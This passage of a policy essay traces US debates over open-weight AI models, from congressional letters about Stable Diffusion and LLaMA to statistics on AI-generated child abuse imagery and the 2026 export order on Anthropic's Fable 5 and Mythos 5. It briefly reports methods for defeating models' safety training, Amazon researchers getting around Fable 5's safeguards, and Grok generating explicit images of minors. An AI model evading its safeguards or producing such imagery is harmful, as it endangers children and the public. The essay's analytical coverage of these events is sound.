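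That is a tiny part of the collection, but finding it changed how researchers explained the models' ability to produce such images. They had assumed, as Mostaque had, that the models combined adult pornography with ordinary photographs of children. The Stanford researchers thought the abuse images had probably made the models better at producing similar ones, though it is unclear by how much. Google had also trained an image model on LAION data, but decided in 2022 not to release it after an audit found pornography and racist slurs in the data.

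An early version of Stable Diffusion was still the most popular model for making explicit pictures, according to the Stanford report. "We can't take that back," Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection told O'Brien and Hadero. The Stanford researchers wanted reputable websites to stop offering the model, which would at least make it harder for new users to find.

The longest series of figures comes from the Internet Watch Foundation, whose analysts assess public reports and also search for material themselves. In 2025 they identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse, 14% more than in 2024. Videos accounted for all of the growth, rising from 13 to 3,443. The two-year total in the foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* implies that still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,586. Still images then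 rose to 6,310 in the first half of 2026 alone, according to Pandey (2026), *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*.

These counts depend on where the analysts look, as the foundation acknowledges, so they are a poor guide to the total. They may also miss many images. Analysts identify AI material partly by its visible mistakes, according to Euronews' *Infinite violations* (2026), and the mistakes are disappearing. AI-generated pictures made up about 1% of the abuse images the foundation acted on in 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The foundation put 65% of the AI-generated videos in the worst legal category, which includes rape and sexual torture, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

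The foundation's analysts saw offenders adopt new open video models as soon as developers released them in 2025, and it thinks their wider availability may have contributed to the rise in videos. The add-on files are more direct evidence. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 adapted models, some of which reproduced the faces of known abuse victims, child actors and young athletes. To make a LoRA, a user needs to run and alter the underlying model, which anyone can do in private with open weights. Some closed developers also let customers adapt their models, but only on the company's computers and under its rules. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, describe the arrival of open image models in 2021 and 2022 as a "significant step-change" that made misuse possible for people with and without technical skills.

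This bears out Eshoo's most serious claim, that people would make sexual images of real children. Her claim that there was a market for such images was true by 2025. The foundation found subscription sites where customers could generate their own images from a choice of modelled children, some clearly based on known victims.

Closed services have also caused similar harm. In early 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, faced a backlash because its chatbot Grok had let users make sexually explicit images of women and minors, according to CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025*. Eshoo had praised the restrictions on a closed model, but a company has to choose to impose them. xAI could still do so after the harm came to light, which Stability AI could not do once it had released its model's weights.

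For many victims, nobody knows which kind of model made the images. British children made 420 reports of suspected fake sexual images of themselves in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of the images may have been made with ordinary photo editing.

### Scrutiny and competition

Stability AI (2023) sent its case for open models to Blumenthal and Hawley on 13 May, about three weeks before they wrote to Meta. The company earned money by adapting its models for other organisations. It argued that outsiders can examine an open model for faults but must trust the developer of a closed one. It said a bank could train an open model on customer records without showing them to another company, and small firms could compete without paying to build a model from scratch. It also noted that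 the US Navy and SpaceX rely on Linux, an operating system that anyone may inspect and modify.

The senators granted much of this in their letter, including the benefits for research and the danger of leaving AI to a few companies. Stability AI also accepted that "extremely powerful models may require additional safeguards". It suggested security guidelines for developers of such models and having cloud companies report very large training runs. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about whether models like LLaMA were already too dangerous to release.

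The Stanford investigation is a good example of outside scrutiny. LAION had published its index of pictures, so researchers elsewhere could find out what was in them. But this required open training data, which developers of open-weight models often keep private. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, thought LAION should not have published the index without much more careful checks. LAION took the index down when it learned of the findings, but models that others had already trained on it stayed in circulation.

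Scrutiny can also help attackers. Kapoor and colleagues say open models enabled researchers to develop a method for finding prompts that defeat an open model's safety training and also work on closed models. Closed developers can use such work to strengthen their own models, but people who want to get round the restrictions can use it too.

On competition, Kapoor and colleagues expect open weights to help companies that build products on top of a model more than companies that want to develop their own. They estimate that the computing Meta used for Llama 2 would have cost about $6 million at 2024 prices, and they doubt that open weights do much to reduce the market power of the few companies that supply AI chips.

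### Intimidation and the interests of closed rivals

Some critics focused on why the senators had written. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a think tank, told VentureBeat that the letter was a "nasty gram" with an unspoken "or else". He expected lawmakers to pressure companies that host open models next, regulating them without passing a law. William Falcon said it "almost feels like OpenAI and Congress are working together now". Steven Weber, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, thought Microsoft was behind the letter, acting through OpenAI, because it feared open competition as it had once feared Linux.

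None of them offered evidence of coordination. Falcon described an impression and said he did not want to encourage conspiracy theories. He had some reason for suspicion, because three weeks before the letter Altman had told the same subcommittee that he supported a new agency to regulate AI. Weber relied on Microsoft's behaviour in the 1990s, but six weeks after the letter Microsoft helped Meta distribute Llama 2, which is hard to reconcile with his theory. The senators also used ChatGPT for several of their examples of abuse, which would be odd if they were acting for OpenAI.

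Thierer's point holds even if there was no conspiracy. Blumenthal and Hawley led a subcommittee that could hold hearings and draft laws, so a company could reasonably take nine pointed questions from them as a warning. A small developer might have given in, but Meta released its next model with fewer restrictions on who could have it.

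## Did the letters change government policy on open weights?

Thierer had predicted that lawmakers would regulate open models through pressure, without passing a law. Eshoo had asked for formal export controls, and the Commerce Department later wrote them for model weights. Blumenthal and Hawley went on to propose legislation.

### From Eshoo's second letter to the study of open weights

Eshoo wrote to the White House again in October 2022, less than a month after her letter on Stable Diffusion, this time about biosecurity. According to DataGuidance, she cited her earlier letter and repeated that AI models released without appropriate safeguards can do harm. She thought the risk was particularly acute in biology, because someone could use a model built for designing new medicines to design lethal molecules. She wanted the government to be as vigilant about such models as about "physical resources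 such as molecules or biologics".

Here Eshoo herself made the link to the Stable Diffusion letter, but the later links are weaker. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for a study of models with widely available weights, a subject close to her concerns. But in the year since her letter, LLaMA had leaked, Meta had released Llama 2 and the Senate had held hearings on AI, so the timing gives no reason to credit Eshoo in particular.

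The evidence of Eshoo's influence is better for a different part of the order. Senator Ed Markey said the order advanced measures on gene synthesis from a bill he had written with Eshoo, according to the Office of Rep. Julia Brownley. Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order, and the measures aimed to have them screen their orders and customers. Screening would make it harder to build a dangerous organism, whatever software had designed it, but would not limit the release of a model.

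The Commerce Department asked for public comments on open weights in February 2024. Stability AI and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, responded. The department published its study that July, and six months later its Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, issued a rule on model weights.

### The export rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced AI models to any foreign country. Officials would judge each application by the destination, the model's performance and the security measures the recipient agreed to. The bureau wanted to keep the weights from being stolen or passed to hostile states, which might use them for cyberattacks or to develop chemical and biological weapons. In describing these risks at the start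 of the rule, it cited intelligence assessments, a Homeland Security report and Biden's memorandum on AI, but no letter from Congress.

Eshoo had asked for export controls because anyone could download Stable Diffusion, but the bureau's rule exempted models with freely available weights, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if training them took more than 10^26 computing operations, the usual threshold for control. Each time someone released a stronger open-weight model, the bureau would therefore have had to stop controlling some closed ones.

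The exemption makes sense because a licence lets the government decide who receives a file, which is pointless once everyone can get it. But it also created an odd incentive, since a developer that might need permission to send its weights to one foreign customer could avoid the requirement by publishing them. Eshoo was concerned about the decision to publish, which the rule left to the developer.

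Companies never had to comply with the rule. Their deadline was 15 May 2025, and on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce what it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive" policies. In May 2026 the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, and officials were still instructed to ignore it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, asked the Commerce Department about the rule's status, and GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) reports that the department had only begun the process of rescinding it. Later accounts often inaccurately describe the rule as already rescinded. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, wrote that Trump rescinded it immediately on retaking office, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* dates the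 rescission to May 2025.

### The controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

A month later the same department imposed export controls on two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released them on 9 June 2026 as versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected partners for defending computer systems. On 12 June, the department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would have to disable both models for every customer because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

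The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

Commerce usually controls exports with a list that classifies items, so exporters can look up whether they need a licence to send one to a particular country. For Anthropic, the department instead used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that it now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. The department had regularly sent such letters to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Rozenshtein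 called the June order the first enforcement of export controls on access to an AI model.

The order also relied on the idea of a "deemed export". If a company in California shows controlled technology to a French engineer in its own office, the law may treat this as an export to France. This applies only if the company released the technology to the engineer. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that Anthropic made no such release to its customers, who typed questions and got answers but never saw the model's weights or code. In 2016 the bureau itself had said that potential access to technology is not a release, and it had treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

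The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic had itself complained that Chinese laboratories did this. The essay compares distillation with working out a program's source code from the version that computers run, which is also possible, though laborious. The export rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

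The two legal provisions the department chose raised further doubts. One concerned military intelligence in specified countries, including Russia and China, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

Open weights would have fit export law better in one respect. Rozenshtein considers weights the easiest part of AI to bring under that law, because they are the technology itself and posting them online gives foreigners a complete copy. But the export rules exclude software that is already widely available, a principle connected with the constitutional protection of free speech. This exclusion gave Anthropic a plausible defence, and it would give a stronger one to the developer of a model that millions of people had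 downloaded.

The practical difference between open and closed models matters more here than the legal one. Anthropic withdrew its models worldwide within hours, which Stability AI could not have done with Stable Diffusion. The measure Eshoo had wanted the government to use on open releases got immediate results in June 2026 because the government applied it to closed models.

### The House members' letter and the end of the controls

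On 18 June, House members Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two from each party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (full text in Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They did not mention Eshoo's letter or the senators'. Eshoo had urged the executive branch to use export controls on AI, and these members wanted it to justify having done so.

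They asked twelve questions, including which laws the department relied on, whether it had consulted the public and other agencies as the law on emerging technology requires, and what evidence it had of a military intelligence risk. They also asked who in the administration could restore access, and by what criteria. Their fifth question was whether the dangerous capability was also present in other public models, "including open weight models, that remain unrestricted". If so, the order had taken a tool away from Anthropic's customers without keeping the capability from anyone who wanted to misuse it.

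Anthropic's own tests suggest that this was the case, at least for what the Amazon researchers had reported. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models identified the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. One of them was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which had released the weights of earlier Kimi K2 models. This is the same question of marginal risk, applied to a closed model. The tests do not show whether Fable 5 could do more harm in other ways if someone found a more powerful way to bypass its safeguards.

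The members asked for a reply by 26 June. That day the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had needed to do to satisfy the government. Lutnick withdrew the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that he attributed the decision to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. It also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, so that officials could test them before release.

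The House letter came early enough that it could have hastened the outcome, but neither Lutnick nor Anthropic gave it as a reason, and they had been negotiating since the order arrived. Eshoo had identified a power that the government would eventually use on AI, but no evidence connects her 2022 request to the order. The department was reacting to a particular report about one model, and the laws it cited did not mention her.

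### The senators' proposals

Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a licensing framework for AI in September 2023, two months after their hearing on the subject. In 2025 they followed it with a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

Licensing follows naturally from their complaint about LLaMA, because it lets the government intervene before the weights are released. It would burden open-weight developers more than closed ones. If a regulator approves a closed model and later discovers a danger, it can order the developer to change the model or shut it down, as Commerce did in June 2026. With open weights, the regulator must get the decision right before release, so it has reason to demand stronger evidence of safety or refuse a licence.

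Congress had not created a licensing system by June 2026, when Rozenshtein still treated whether to have one as an open question. He thought Congress would have to provide proper standards and a defined process if the government wanted to switch frontier models on and off. Amodei, who had testified at the senators' hearing in 2023, published an essay that month arguing that the government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. Three years after the LLaMA letter, people were still proposing what the senators had wanted. The government had used export law to exercise a similar power over one model for less than three weeks, without the rules that a licensing statute could supply.

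### Eshoo's opposition to SB 1047

California came closer to passing a law. In 2024 its legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener on models that cost at least $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to disclose how they prevented catastrophic harm and when they would shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them if a model caused such harm. Supporters of open models objected that this would make developers answerable for what other people did with their weights. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, feared that a developer could test a model properly and still be liable after someone else altered it. Wiener made several changes in response. One of them, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, protected anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting a model.

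Eshoo opposed the bill. On 15 August 2024 she and seven other California Democrats in the House asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* quotes their argument that it is "unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what end users do". Four days later she and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to the speaker of the state assembly.

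In that second letter, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) called openness "critical to the transparency and safety" of advanced AI. They argued that the bill would push developers towards closed models and strengthen the large companies that already dominated the field. They also doubted it would work, since a developer could release a model in another state and Californians could still download it. They acknowledged that malicious people can abuse open models, but they wanted lawmakers to concentrate on misuse that was already happening, such as scams and pornography made without the subject's consent.

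Much of this fits with what Eshoo wrote in 2022. Her letter on Stable Diffusion was also about misuse that had already begun. SB 1047 would not have covered that model, which cost far less than $100 million to train. She had supported wider access to AI from the start, and in 2024 she and Lofgren backed the part of the bill that would have funded public computing for research. She had also always appealed to the federal government, and she and Lofgren thought states should leave this subject to it.

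However, her position on the developer's responsibility had changed. In 2022 she blamed Stability AI for misuse that it should have foreseen. Two years later she signed a letter that called it unreasonable to expect developers to control their users completely. The statements are compatible if she meant that a developer must take precautions but need not guarantee the result. Even so, she had moved from criticising a developer to warning the state against asking too much of developers. Her argument about other states would also have been a good objection to her own request for export controls, since Stable Diffusion was partly a German project.

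Eshoo's position changed most clearly on biological weapons. In October 2022 she wanted the government to treat dangerous models as it treats dangerous materials. In August 2024 she and Lofgren proposed controlling "physical tools" instead, and wrote that restricting open models would do little to stop anyone building such weapons. That argument would also apply to the models in her 2022 letter, which were made to design molecules, because a person who has designed a lethal molecule still has to make it. She may, however, have had different software in mind in 2024.

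Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He said the bill imposed strict standards on large models even for basic functions, without considering whether they were used in risky settings. Google, Mozilla and others had made similar appeals to him, so the appeal from members of Congress was at most part of the reason for the veto.

### Federal policy after June 2026

The Trump administration supported open weights in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and the June 2026 order did not formally change that policy. But the reasoning behind the order is hard to reconcile with that policy. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI export policy under Biden, said in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that if the government believed one way around Fable 5's safeguards justified taking the model offline, he could not see how it could "possibly permit an open-source Mythos". He wondered whether the government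 would tell open developers to stop when they reached that level, which he guessed might take about eight months.

The government could give that order to Meta but not to a Chinese company. McGuire noted that the United States can regulate the most capable models only if their developers are within American jurisdiction, and he expected other countries to reach the same level very soon. He favoured restricting chip exports to China to delay its developers and give the United States time to design better rules. The January 2025 rule had combined such restrictions with its control on weights, and the administration had stopped enforcing both.

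The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet, which would give the government a stronger legal basis for an order like the one to Anthropic. It would increase the government's power over closed models, but not over open weights that people had already downloaded.
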